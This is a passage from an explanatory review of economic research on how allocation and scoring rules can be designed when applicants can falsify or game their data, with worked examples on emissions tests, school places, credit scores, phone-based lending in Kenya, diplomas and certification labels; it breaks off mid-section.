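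Every such transport problem has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. In the dual, a planner sets a price at each location, keeping price differences below the cost of transport so that no producer gains by moving goods. If the prices are interpreted as the chances of getting a place, this condition is the falsification-proofness constraint.

### The price of honesty and its value

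Perez-Richet and Skreta compare this rule with the authority's best rule when it allows falsification, which they derived in their earlier work on emissions tests. When the authority insists on honesty, it gives up a share of its surplus, called the "price of honesty", and applicants' total payoff rises by a percentage called the "value of honesty".

At γ = 1.5 in the emissions example, the regulator's payoff falls by 4.4 per cent, from 0.400 to 0.382, while the manufacturer's rises by 209 per cent, from 0.13 to 0.40. With a logarithmic cost, which is less sharply curved, the loss is 6.25 per cent and the gain 144 per cent. Both comparisons use the level of gaming ability at which applicants gain most, but in both examples the percentage gain exceeds the percentage loss at every level that Perez-Richet and Skreta plot. The two percentages have different bases, and the gain is large partly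 because the unconstrained rule leaves applicants so little. In absolute terms, the regulator loses about 0.02 and the manufacturer gains 0.27.

They also prove that, under increasing differences, no applicant is worse off with the honest rule. The faster the cost of each extra point of exaggeration falls, the better the honest rule performs. If the cost function is curved enough, the price gets arbitrarily close to zero. The value can then grow without limit, provided that even the best applicants would have to falsify under the unconstrained rule.

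The results are much less favourable when the cost of a lie rises in proportion to its size. If a lie of x costs x/2, the price of honesty is 8.3 per cent and its value is 100 per cent. If it costs x/5, requiring honesty lowers the authority's surplus from 0.267 to 0.213, but applicants get 0.32 either way, so the value is zero.

An authority that cares about more than surplus may want honesty for its own sake. Suppose it adds ζ times applicants' payoffs to its objective and subtracts ξ times the amount spent on falsifying, to allow for harm to others. Caring about applicants makes it willing to admit anyone worth at least −ζ. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, under increasing differences and a mild condition on the cost of faking a lower score, the honest rule is the best of all rules if

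c(σ(ξ) | σ(−ζ)) ≥ 1,

where σ(x) is the score at which an applicant is worth x. In words, faking must cost at least the value of a place for anyone trying to get from a worth of −ζ to a worth of ξ.

The reason is that when an applicant is indifferent about falsifying, each unit she spends on it raises her probability of getting a place by one unit, so her own payoff does not change. The authority gains her worth and loses ξ, so it wants her to falsify only if she is worth more than ξ. The condition ensures that everyone worth more than ξ is already guaranteed a place.

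In the example with a cost of x/2, the condition becomes ζ + ξ ≥ 2, which is demanding because the best applicant is worth only 2. Without such weights, the authority may prefer some falsification even under a falsification-proof rule. Applicants between 0 and 1 are indifferent between honesty and faking a 1, and if they all faked it, the surplus would rise from 0.367 to 0.383. The case for honesty in such an example therefore rests largely on harm to other people. The Danish study measures this harm, but it remains uncertain in the German figures.

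### When the authority misjudges the cost

The honest rule depends on knowing the cost of lying. If the authority designs the straight-line rule for a cost of x/2 when the true cost is x/3, everyone between −2 and 1 fakes a 1, and the surplus falls from 0.367 to zero. The high cut-off at 2 would still yield 0.3 after the same mistake. The opposite error does much less harm. If the authority planned for x/3 when the true cost was x/2, everyone would be honest and the surplus would be 0.325. The authority should therefore plan for a cost at the low end of what it thinks possible.

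Applicants may also differ in ways the authority cannot see. For example, a family with an aunt living next to a popular school can more easily register a false address. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Online Appendix to Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, show that a rule has to deter the applicants who find falsifying easiest relative to how much they value a place. If the burden of falsifying is x/4 for some applicants and x/2 for the rest, the slope has to fall to one quarter for everyone, and the surplus drops to 0.267.

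That may be too much to give up for a few people. If the authority kept the steeper rule and let the applicants who can lie easily cheat, all of them would get places, at an average loss of 0.5 each. If their scores are distributed like everyone else's, the authority still does better this way as long as they make up less than about 11 per cent of applicants. Where it can see which group an applicant belongs to, it can give each group its own rule.

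A fixed cost of lying makes the problem easier. The appendix shows that if any lie, however small, costs an extra k, the chance of a place can jump by k at the eligibility threshold, while rising at the same rate as before on either side. With k = 0.5 added to the cost of x/2, the chance rises from 0 per cent at −0.5 to 25 per cent just below 0, jumps to 75 per cent at 0, and reaches 100 per cent at 0.5. The surplus rises to 0.396. Once k is as large as the value of a place, the sharp cut-off is falsification-proof.

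False addresses probably fit this case well, since the paperwork is much the same whether a family lives two kilometres from the school or ten. Copenhagen's demand for proof made any move harder to fake but did not change the admission rule. Demanding documents may be simpler for a city than running a lottery, though officials have to read them and families who really move have to supply them.

### Asking applicants about themselves

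*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) shows that an authority that wants every applicant to submit her natural score gains nothing by also asking how easily she could falsify it or how much she wants a place. Applicants can lie in their answers without penalty, so those with the same score would all give whichever answer brought the best chance of a place. The authority can therefore do equally well with a rule that depends on scores alone.

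Answers can matter if the authority is willing to let some people falsify. In one example, a college wants to admit every high scorer and the low scorers who like football. Faking a high score costs as much as admission is worth. If the college cares only about whom it admits, it can require a high score. Low scorers are then indifferent about faking one, and in the equilibrium the college wants, only the football fans do so.

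But falsifying their scores then uses up everything the football fans gain from admission. A college that also wants to reduce this waste might ask applicants whether they like football. It could admit every low scorer who says yes, but require a high score from only some of them, chosen at random. Low scorers who say no would get a small chance of admission on their true scores. With the right probabilities, both groups would be willing to answer truthfully. The scheme is hard to imagine in practice, since the college would have to tell some applicants to submit scores that both sides knew to be false.

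### Lotteries among people near the line

Another objection is that the honest rule decides many cases at random. A patient could lose a liver to someone less ill by chance, and could reasonably call that unfair. In organ allocation, part of the lost surplus is patients' survival, so even a 4 per cent loss may be too much.

Perez-Richet and Skreta note that their constraint can also be read as a limit on inequality, because it stops applicants with similar scores from having very different chances. Honest applicants at −0.01 and 0.01 get opposite results under a sharp cut-off at 0, but their chances differ by one percentage point under the straight-line rule. The cut-off is also less impartial than it looks if the people just above it got there by falsifying, and in Denmark the better-off falsified more often.

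The case for a lottery still holds when there are fewer places than deserving applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta keep the same rule but raise the threshold until the number of applicants admitted matches the number of places. If the authority in the straight-line example had places for only 20 per cent of applicants, the threshold would rise from 0 to 1. An applicant's chance of a place would then rise from zero at a score of 0 to 100 per cent at a score of 2.

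This assumes a population so large that no applicant's result depends on who else applies. Li and Qiu (2026) model the competition directly in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*. A planner has a fixed number of places for a larger number of applicants, who can inflate their scores at a constant cost per point. She cares about the winners' merit and about all the applicants' payoffs, net of what they spend on inflating their scores.

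In one example, two applicants compete for one place. Each has a true score below θ with probability θ², and inflating a score costs 1 per point. If the place went to the applicant with the higher score, someone with a score of θ would win with probability θ². Raising that score slightly would increase the chance of winning at a rate of 2θ per point, which exceeds the cost only when θ is above ½, so slight inflation would benefit only applicants with true scores above ½.

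The best rule divides the scores into three ranges. In the bottom range, the higher score wins and nobody inflates. If both applicants are in the middle range, a lottery decides. The higher score gets better odds, but the odds rise slowly enough with the score that neither applicant inflates. In the top range, the higher score wins again and applicants do inflate, but they spend less on it because the lottery keeps applicants in the middle range from inflating. Li and Qiu prove that it is never best to reduce the incentive to inflate only partially, so in any range of scores the planner either removes it completely or allocates strictly by rank.

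When applicants and places are both numerous, as in college admissions, the lottery covers scores on both sides of the cut-off. This holds if the planner gives any positive weight to applicants' payoffs. A rule that prevents all falsification is much harder to justify, and applicants somewhat above the lottery range may still inflate their scores. Perez-Richet and Skreta's rule also randomises around the threshold, but it flattens the odds across scores enough that nobody has a reason to falsify.

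With a single prize and very many applicants, the best rule looks more and more like a contest in which the highest score wins. Li and Qiu show that the planner would still do worse by running that contest than by using the best rule, and that the proportional loss does not shrink to zero as the number of applicants grows. The few applicants near the very top put great effort into beating one another, although they are almost equally good. Drawing lots among them avoids most of that effort and lowers the winner's merit only slightly.

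There is little evidence on how people respond to such lotteries. Li and Qiu cite Krishna and colleagues' 2022 study of college admissions in Turkey, which found that assigning seats at random among lower-scoring students would reduce stress for all students.

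## Credit scores and search rankings: how much weight to put on data people can change

American credit scores depend partly on the share of available credit a borrower uses. Borrowers can lower that share by spreading the same spending over more cards, without becoming any more likely to repay. Website owners rewrite their pages to climb the search rankings, and some online sellers buy fake reviews. The emissions regulator simply approved or rejected, but here a slightly better figure brings a slightly lower interest rate or a slightly higher place on the page, so there is no pass mark to raise. The evaluator must instead decide how much weight to give data that people can change.

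### Equal and unequal gaming

Suppose one website deserves a relevance score of 5 and another deserves a 3. If both owners inflate their scores by 2, the search company sees 7 and 5 and can subtract 2 from each to recover the true scores. But if only the owner of the weaker site knows how to inflate, both sites show a 5. Subtracting the average inflation of 1 would rate both at 4, and the company still couldn't tell which was better.

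Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model senders who differ in both their natural scores and their gaming ability, either of which can produce a high score. As senders gain more from a high score, or find it easier to produce one, their scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural scores. This problem doesn't arise in Spence's model because the applicants who find education easier are always the ones the employer wants.

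### Choosing the weight

How strongly should the evaluator react to such data? In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) consider a designer who sees a score x and sets an allocation y, such as a place in the rankings, by the rule y = βx + β₀. She wants y to equal the sender's natural score η and loses the square of the difference. The sender wants y to be high. Raising his score from η to x costs him

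(x − η)² / (2mγ),

where γ is his own gaming ability and m is how easily everyone can change the data. One more point of x brings him β and costs him (x − η)/(mγ), so he stops at

x = η + mβγ.

The weight β therefore affects the quality of the data as well as how the designer uses it. A higher weight gives everyone more reason to inflate their data, which makes the data noisier because some people inflate more than others.

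Frankel and Kartik split the designer's loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if she made the best linear use of the scores she receives. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using those scores in any other way.

Take m = 1, and let η and γ be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the designer always subtracts the average inflation, her total loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

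The first term is the loss from reacting too little to real differences, and the second is the loss from reacting to differences in gaming. Regressing natural scores on observed scores would give a weight of 1/(1 + β²).

A naive designer runs that regression on data from before anyone had a reason to game, and gets a weight of 1. Once people respond, her loss is 1, the same as if she had ignored the data and treated everyone alike. It would be higher if she also forgot to subtract the average inflation. If she reruns the regression on new data each time people adjust, her weights go 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and eventually settle at 0.68, the fixed point where the regression gives the weight she is already using.

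| Rule | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

A designer who can commit does better with a flatter rule that has a weight of 0.59. People then inflate less, so the data become more reliable, and a new regression would give a weight of 0.74. She has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway, because switching to 0.74 would reduce her loss to 0.258 only until people noticed. Once they adjusted, her loss would rise to 0.370.

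Flattening helps because the fixed point already makes the best use of the scores it produces, so a small change in the weight barely increases misallocation loss. Cutting the weight by 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 to misallocation loss but reduces information loss by 0.0064. A cut ten times as large reduces information loss by ten times as much but adds about ninety times as much misallocation loss, so the designer stops at 0.59. Economists describe this trade-off as a first-order gain against a second-order loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive fixed point, whatever the variances and the correlation.

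However, the best weight can be above the naive weight of 1. Sellers with poor products may buy the most fake reviews, which narrows the visible gap between good and bad sellers. If poor quality is strongly correlated with gaming and gaming is modest, the designer should widen the gap again with a weight above 1.

### Competition and extra users

A large search company can choose a flat rule because websites respond to its rule in particular, but a small bank cannot. If every bank put a weight of 0.59 on credit data, one bank could cut its own loss from 0.289 to 0.258 by switching to 0.74, since borrowers would not change their behaviour for one lender among many. Other banks would follow, borrowers would inflate more, and the market would end up at the fixed point, with a loss of 0.318 for everyone. Frankel and Kartik see the same problem in college admissions, where each college makes full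 use of test scores and the scores become less accurate for all of them. They suggest that government intervention, or even collusion, could improve accuracy.

New users of the data can do similar damage. If landlords began to check credit scores too, borrowers would have more to gain from a good one. If this doubled m, the fixed point would fall from 0.68 to 0.5 and the banks' loss would rise from 0.318 to 0.5, even though the banks had changed only their weights. *Muddled Information* describes this as an externality between observers.

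### Letting someone else combine the data

A bank that cannot commit to putting less weight on the data may still benefit if it never sees the raw data. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies an intermediary, such as the company behind the FICO credit score, that observes several pieces of data about a borrower and commits to a formula for combining them. The bank sees only the score and then decides as it likes, so the score must be correct on average or the bank will adjust it.

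With a single piece of data, any linear score that depends on the data lets the lender work back to it, so the intermediary cannot help. With two or more it usually can. Suppose creditworthiness has a variance of 1. The length of a borrower's credit history measures it with an error variance of 1, and nobody can change it. His card use measures it more accurately, with an error variance of ¼, but borrowers can improve that figure, and their ability to do so has a variance of 16. Ball's equations then give these results:

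| What the lender sees or does | Weight on history | Weight on card use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both; gaming impossible | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Sees both | 0.367 | 0.266 | 0.367 |
| Sees only the score | 0.419 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Sees both and commits to weights | 0.391 | 0.219 | 0.354 |

The score underweights card use to discourage gaming and overweights history so that it remains correct on average. A lender who could see both figures would want weights of 0.340 on history and 0.321 on card use. Borrowers would expect that and game their card use more, which would lead to the outcome in the second row. A lender who sees only the score cannot separate the two figures, so she can do no better than accept the formula. She is better off without the separate figures, and borrowers spend 29 per cent less on gaming.

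When the errors in the different data are unrelated, Ball finds that the formula underweights a piece of data more, relative to what a regression would recommend, the lower its value of

σ_ε³ / σ_δ,

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of its error and σ_δ that of people's ability to game it. Data lose weight when gaming ability is very unequal, as one might expect. They also lose weight relative to the regression when they are accurate, because lenders rely heavily on accurate data and so give borrowers more reason to distort them. If the ratio is the same for all the data, the best score does no better than full disclosure.

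The gains from the score are modest. In the example, gaming raises the lender's error by 0.2, and using the score removes 0.011 of that increase. In Ball's own example, the two pieces of data are equally accurate, and gaming ability is twice as spread out on one as on the other. The score changes the weights from 0.338 and 0.285 to 0.350 and 0.273, reducing the error by less than 0.2 per cent. Frankel and Kartik limit themselves to linear rules, as does Ball, who also shows that a nonlinear rule can do better when gaming ability varies enough.

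### A field experiment in Kenya

All these rules require the designer to know how easily people can change each piece of data. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised 2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this and tested the resulting rules on real people. They modelled the setting on Kenya's "digital credit" apps, which lend money based on how applicants use their phones. According to one press report they cite, a fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out a lender's rules over several months and took $30,000 in a day.

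Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people directly. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use over about 16 weeks. In the first stage, the app offered simple weekly rewards, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250. From the responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. A reward of one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while the same reward for each person called during working hours led them to call 0.5 more people on average. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

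In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. For some participants, a standard machine-learning method set the payment rule, which added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. For others, the researchers used a rule designed to account for gaming. It put slightly less weight on calls and much less on texts sent, ignored most texts received, and subtracted a little for texts in the evening. Some participants learned only which trait the app was predicting, while others saw the exact rule and a calculator for their earnings.

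The errors below measure, in dollars, how far payments differed from what each person's actual income would have earned:

| Conditions | Standard rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.574 | 3.583 |
| Incentive, rule secret | 3.549 | 3.525 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed | 3.675 | 3.484 |

As the theory predicts, the adjusted rule did slightly worse than the standard rule on honest data and better once people knew how to game it. When the rules were disclosed, the adjusted rule did 5 per cent better for income and 12 per cent better on average across all the characteristics the researchers tried to guess. Across those characteristics, disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 17 per cent and the adjusted rule's by 6 per cent.

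These figures are encouraging but imprecise. The income comparison under disclosure is based on 90 person-weeks for one rule and 74 for the other, and Björkegren and colleagues give no standard errors for it. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so most of the error had nothing to do with gaming. The adjusted rule did 0.10 dollars better with gamers than on honest data. Gaming can in principle improve a prediction if the right people do it, but the difference may equally be due to chance. It is half as large as the advantage the experiment was meant to measure.

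The usual practice in industry is to keep the rule secret and retrain it when it stops working. Retraining led to a stable rule in the example with a single score, but not in a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues with three kinds of behaviour, in which the most informative was also the easiest to fake. The first rule had an average squared error of 0.27 on honest data and about 3,960 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced this to 626, but the next rule relied on the easily faked behaviour again, and after a thousand rounds the rules were still alternating between large errors and even larger ones. A rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of 1.94, assuming the designer knew how hard it was for each person to change their behaviour. When the designer's estimates of this difficulty were twice the true level and left out the interactions between behaviours, the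 error was 10.83.

### Who pays for accuracy

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. In the version that Hardt and co-authors published in 2016, an institution announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then change their data in response. Any given change is equally hard for everyone. The institution chooses the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded, which is usually a stricter cut-off, like the emissions regulator's higher pass mark.

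Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object that this counts only the institution's interests. They define the social burden of a rule as the least money or effort that deserving people would need to spend to be accepted, averaged across those people, whether or not they choose to spend it. They prove that this burden must rise if an institution becomes more accurate than it would be with the ordinary cut-off.

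Suppose borrowers' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a lender wants to accept only those above 0.5. A loan is worth 1 to a borrower, and each 0.1 he adds to his apparent chance of repaying costs him 0.4. Borrowers whose true chance is between 0.25 and 0.5 will then inflate it to get a loan.

| Cut-off | Borrowers accepted | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
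| 0.5 | above 0.25 | 68.8% | 0.17 |
| 0.625 | above 0.375 | 73.4% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | above 0.5 | 75.0% | 0.56 |

The highest cut-off gives the lender the most accurate decisions but more than triples the burden on people who would repay. The middle cut-off achieves three-quarters of the gain in accuracy with two-fifths of the extra burden. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose an intermediate cut-off.

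They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. If a small group in this example had to pay twice as much for each improvement, its burden would be 0.33 at the lowest cut-off and 1.13 at the highest, so the gap between it and everyone else would grow from 0.17 to 0.56. At the highest cut-off, the lender would also turn away members of the group with chances between 0.5 and 0.625, although it wants to lend to them.

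A flatter rule, which puts less weight on data people can change, avoids much of this conflict. In Frankel and Kartik's example, moving from the naive weight to the best weight the designer can commit to makes decisions more accurate and cuts spending on gaming by about two-thirds. Their result differs from that of Milli and colleagues because the latter assume that people with the same prospects face the same cost of gaming. Gaming then leaves people ranked correctly, and the lender only has to move the cutoff. When people differ in their ability to game, gaming distorts the ranking, and the designer gains accuracy by giving them less reason to do it.

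Flattening also hurts the strongest candidates, who get less than they deserve whether or not they game. Someone whose natural score is one point above average, and who games as much as the average person, gets 0.59 more than the average allocation under the committed rule, compared with 0.68 more at the fixed point.

Language models may also make it easier for people to game scores. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) asked two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, how people should divide their effort to improve their scores under a classifier. The models did not have the exact scoring formula, yet in most of the five settings their advice raised scores by as much as the theoretical best response, though the effort sometimes outweighed the benefit. If everyone followed such advice, people would probably game more, but they might do so more equally, and a designer can correct for gaming that everyone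 does equally.

### When gaming is real improvement

A borrower can also reduce his card use by paying off debt. That improves his score, as spreading the debt over more cards would, but it also makes him more likely to repay. Kleinberg and Raghavan raised this objection in a 2019 paper on how classifiers lead people to invest effort. A student who studies for an exam may learn the subject, so a rule that discourages every way of raising a score would discourage learning too.

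The earlier example can be changed to allow for this. Suppose a share r of each person's inflation is real, so that his true quality becomes η + rβγ. With the average subtracted as before, the designer's loss is

(1 − β)² + β²(β − r)².

If r is 0, the best weight is 0.59, as before. If r is one half, the fixed point is about 0.80 and the best weight is about 0.78, so flattening makes little difference. If r is 1, meaning all the improvement is real, the naive weight of 1 is best and the loss is zero. A designer who values the improvement itself, as well as an accurate estimate of it, has reason to choose an even higher weight.

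Gaming ability can be valuable even if inflating the score has no value in itself. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses. Frankel and Kartik consider a designer who cares about a weighted average of natural score and gaming ability. If m = 1 and the two are uncorrelated, she should still make the rule flatter than the fixed point when gaming ability has less than about 38 per cent of the weight, and steeper when it has more.

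The designer therefore needs to know which changes in the data are real. Björkegren and colleagues point out that she could use only data that have a causal effect on the outcome, so that any response to the rule is productive, but that she may then have to discard good predictors. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, separate three aims: to predict outcomes accurately after people have responded, to get people to improve their outcomes, and to learn which features affect those outcomes. For linear settings, they give efficient methods for each aim, in which she tries a series of rules and observes how people respond. If borrowers reduce their card use under a new rule and default just as often, the reduction was only gaming. But these experiments require her to make real decisions under rules that may turn out to be bad.

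## Diplomas and quality labels: when coarse or noisy grades work better

People sometimes put effort into looking good without improving anything. In Spence's model, what applicants spend on education is wasted unless employers make good use of what they learn about applicants from it. A university can show employers every mark, a class of degree, or only whether the student passed. Coarse grades hide differences between students but also give them less to compete for.

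### Every mark or one pass mark

In a constructed example, students' quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reaching level a of education costs a student a/x, and her wage equals the quality employers expect of her. The average wage is 0.5 whatever employers see, so students as a group can gain only by spending less on education.

Suppose first that employers see each student's exact level, and let A(x) be the level that a student of quality x chooses. She could pass for a slightly better student by studying a little more. Each unit of apparent quality would raise her wage by 1 and cost her A′(x)/x. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so A′(x) = x and A(x) = x²/2. Her total cost is then x/2, half her wage, and the average over all students is 0.25.

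Now suppose employers see only whether a student reached a pass mark, which the university sets so that the median student is just willing to reach it. Those who pass have an average quality of 0.75 and the others 0.25, so passing raises the wage by 0.5. A mark of 0.25 costs the median student 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, exactly what she gains. Better students pay 0.25/x, and average spending across all students is

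∫ 0.25/x dx, from x = ½ to 1, = 0.25 ln 2 ≈ 0.173.

When employers see everything, their estimates of quality have a variance of 1/12, the same as quality itself. With the pass mark, their estimate is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, which has a variance of 1/16. The pass mark therefore keeps three-quarters of the variance and cuts spending by 31 per cent.

The height of the mark also matters. A mark that only the top quarter reach is as informative as one that only the bottom quarter miss, since both keep 56 per cent of the variance. But the high mark takes 0.108 in effort and the low one takes 0.173, because fewer students work for the high mark and those who do find the work easier.

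### What full visibility costs

The loss of half the wage is the textbook case of the formula β/(β + σ) in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*. To derive it, Frankel and Kartik let a sender of quality θ earn sθ^β when the receiver knows her quality, and pay D(a)θ^(−σ) for action a. To stop her from passing for someone slightly better, D has to rise with quality at the rate sβθ^(β−1) × θ^σ. Adding this up from zero gives

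D = sβθ^(β+σ) / (β + σ),

and multiplying by θ^(−σ) gives a cost of β/(β + σ) times her reward.

The waste does not depend on the shape of D, which describes how hard each level is to reach. So, as Frankel and Kartik conclude, making college admission tests shorter or tougher may have no effect on the waste. A test that increased able students' advantage would reduce it, because it would raise σ.

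Whether the information is worth the waste depends on how employers use it. Frankel and Kartik consider firms that invest more in workers they believe to be better. In one case, where β = 2, full separation beats hiring everyone as if they were average only if the ratio of the standard deviation of quality to its mean exceeds √(2/σ). This ratio is 0.58 for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, so full separation is better only if σ is above 6.

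Competition for a fixed prize increases the waste. When N candidates compete for one place, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ = 1, they waste (N − 1)/N of their expected winnings, which is half with two candidates and 90 per cent with ten. Extra places reduce the waste.

### Which distinctions to keep

Between full visibility and none there are many possible sets of grades. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Labels*, looks for the set that maximises the receiver's gain minus the senders' costs. Rank the senders by quality from q = 0 to q = 1, and let s(q) be what one unit of action costs the sender at rank q. The mimicry pressure at q is

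L(q) = (∫ s(t) dt, from t = q to 1) / s(q).

Whitmeyer proves that a boundary between two grades makes senders lose at least L(q) times the jump in reward across it. The sender at the boundary must be indifferent about crossing it, which determines the extra action needed, and everyone ranked above must take that extra action too. In the diploma example, L(q) = q ln(1/q), which is 0.347 at the median. Multiplying by the wage jump of 0.5 gives 0.173 again.

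The main theorem is that certifying everyone exactly is never best if costs and rewards change smoothly with quality and even the worst sender could signal at a finite cost. Suppose quality in the example runs from 1 to 2 instead. Exact certificates then cost 0.403 on average. If the university gives the bottom tenth a free default label, the student at 1.1 needs an action of 0.055 to rise above it, compared with 0.105 under exact certificates, and every better student also needs 0.05 less. Average spending falls by 9 per cent, while the variance of employers' estimates falls by only 0.1 per cent, because the students with the default label are nearly equal in quality.

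In general, the saving from a small default group is proportional to its size, and the receiver's loss is proportional to the cube of its size, so a small enough group is always worth having. Merging grades at the top has no comparable benefit, because hardly anyone ranks above the boundaries between those grades and bears the burden they impose.

In the original example, a student of quality 0 cannot study at any price, so a default label saves only what the students under it would have spent. It is still worthwhile. In the table, the total is students' spending plus three times the average squared error in employers' estimates:

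| What employers see | Average spending | Variance kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level | 0.250 | 100% | 0.250 |
| Exact levels above the median only | 0.188 | 87.5% | 0.219 |
| Pass mark at the median | 0.173 | 75% | 0.236 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0.250 |

The pass mark beats both extremes only if the weight on errors is between about 2.8 and 3.7, and throughout that range, reporting exact levels above the median works even better.

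Whitmeyer also gives conditions under which a default label with exact certificates above it is the best of all designs. One is that L is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as q rises. This conflicts with the paper's assumption that costs fall strictly with quality, which makes the second derivative of L at q = 1, s′(1)/s(1), negative. The proof therefore does not establish when this design is best.

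Another theorem shows that if splitting any group narrower than δ in rank does more harm than good, the best design has at most 1 + 2/δ grades. With more grades, two neighbouring ones would together span less than δ, and the designer would gain by merging them.

### Getting people to apply

In the diploma example, coarse grades help only the students. An employer who bears none of the students' costs would rather see everything, but she can gain from coarse grades if they change who takes part.

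Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, study a certifier who measures quality perfectly and wants the public to estimate it as accurately as possible. Applying for certification is voluntary and takes the same amount of time and trouble, c, for every firm. A firm's payoff is the quality the public expects of it, minus c if it applies.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and applying for certification costs c = 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, the marginal applicant has quality x, and the firms that stay out average x/2. The marginal applicant is indifferent when x − 0.4 = x/2, so only firms above 0.8 apply. A pass mark at 0.5 attracts half of all firms, because passing raises the public's estimate from 0.25 to 0.75. An "honours" scheme attracts 60% of firms. It gives the same pass to every firm between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above that.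 A pass then raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, which just covers the cost.

| Scheme | Firms that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours | 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, for any positive c and a wide class of quality distributions, the most informative scheme is always either pass–fail or honours, never exact scores. A certifier using exact scores can add a narrow pass grade just below the cut-off. This removes the best firms from the large uncertified group, which makes estimates for that whole group more accurate. The new grade contains so few firms, all nearly alike, that pooling them loses almost no information.

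If certifiers use coarse grades to attract applicants, compulsory labels should be finer. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found exact or fine grades on 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries and on all 5 compulsory ones. But five compulsory labels is a small sample, and governments may differ from private certifiers in other ways.

### Seeing less to learn more

A receiver can also gain from seeing the sender's action less clearly. In the earlier example, a chief operations officer learned more about a branch when an intermediary partly hid the manager's investment choice from her. *Bayesian Elicitation* gives a method for finding the best amount to hide. The intermediary only needs to recommend an action to the receiver, and she must be willing to take it. Each type of sender must also prefer his own choice to any other, given the recommendations each would lead to.

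Whitmeyer first drops the second requirement, as if the receiver could commit to obey. Let p be the chance that the officer closes the branch after the manager invests, and r the chance after he does not. Suppose managers invest only if their branch is viable, which has a probability of 2/3. The officer then maximises

⅔(1 − p) + ⅓r.

The manager of an unviable branch gets 3 − 2r from not investing and 2 − 2p from investing, so r can be at most p + ½. The best choice is p = 0 and r = ½, the rule described earlier. Once each type's choice is fixed, the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so the problem is a linear programme. With finitely many types and messages, she can solve one programme for each combination of choices and take the best result.

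With two actions, she will also want to follow the rule's recommendation. Without information she would keep the branch open, and the best rule must do at least as well as that. The rule differs from always staying open only when it recommends closing, so closing must be right on average in those cases. In the remaining cases, the argument for staying open is at least as strong as before.

This reasoning fails when the receiver has three actions. In Whitmeyer's counterexample, she can fight a sender, leave him alone or take a safe action worth ½ to her. If she can commit to a rule in advance, the best one sometimes has her take the safe action against a sender she knows is weak. Without that commitment, she would fight him, because fighting a weak sender is worth 1 to her.

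Senders may also have to randomise when there are three actions. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, recast here as a purchase, a quarter of suppliers are poor, a quarter middling and half good. They have two messages available and want an order of any size. The buyer's payoffs are:

| | Poor | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small order | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| No order | 1 | 0 | 1 |

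Poor suppliers will send a different message from good ones only if it still brings them an order. The buyer is willing to place a small order with a mix of poor and middling suppliers if at most 13/24 of them are poor, so some middling suppliers have to send the same message as the poor ones. She would rather place large orders with middling suppliers, so no more of them should do this than necessary. In the best equilibrium, each middling supplier does so with probability 11/13, and the buyer's expected payoff is 67/52, or about 1.288. Whitmeyer puts her best payoff without randomising at 1.25, from ignoring the messages, but she can get 1.271 if all the middling suppliers send the same message as the poor ones. This is still less than 1.288. With a third message, the middling suppliers could identify themselves and the intermediary could do the mixing.

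Laboratory evidence on such intermediaries is mixed. Whitmeyer cites two experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim. In one, noise made senders much more truthful, but it also destroyed information, and that loss could outweigh the gain. In the other, an intermediary led senders to reveal more, and receivers did better.

### When a more precise test backfires

Few receivers can hire an intermediary, but many can choose between a precise test and a rough one. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies a receiver who sees an applicant's effort plus random noise and then approves or rejects him. An applicant of type θ loses e/θ by exerting effort e and gains 1 if approved. The receiver would reject everyone if she had no information, and she cannot commit to a standard in advance.

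In the example that Si and Zhou plot, types are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and approving type θ is worth θ − 11 to the receiver. Perfect decisions would bring her 0.8. The following figures come from solving their equations for noise with a double-exponential distribution, in the equilibrium where some applicants make an effort:

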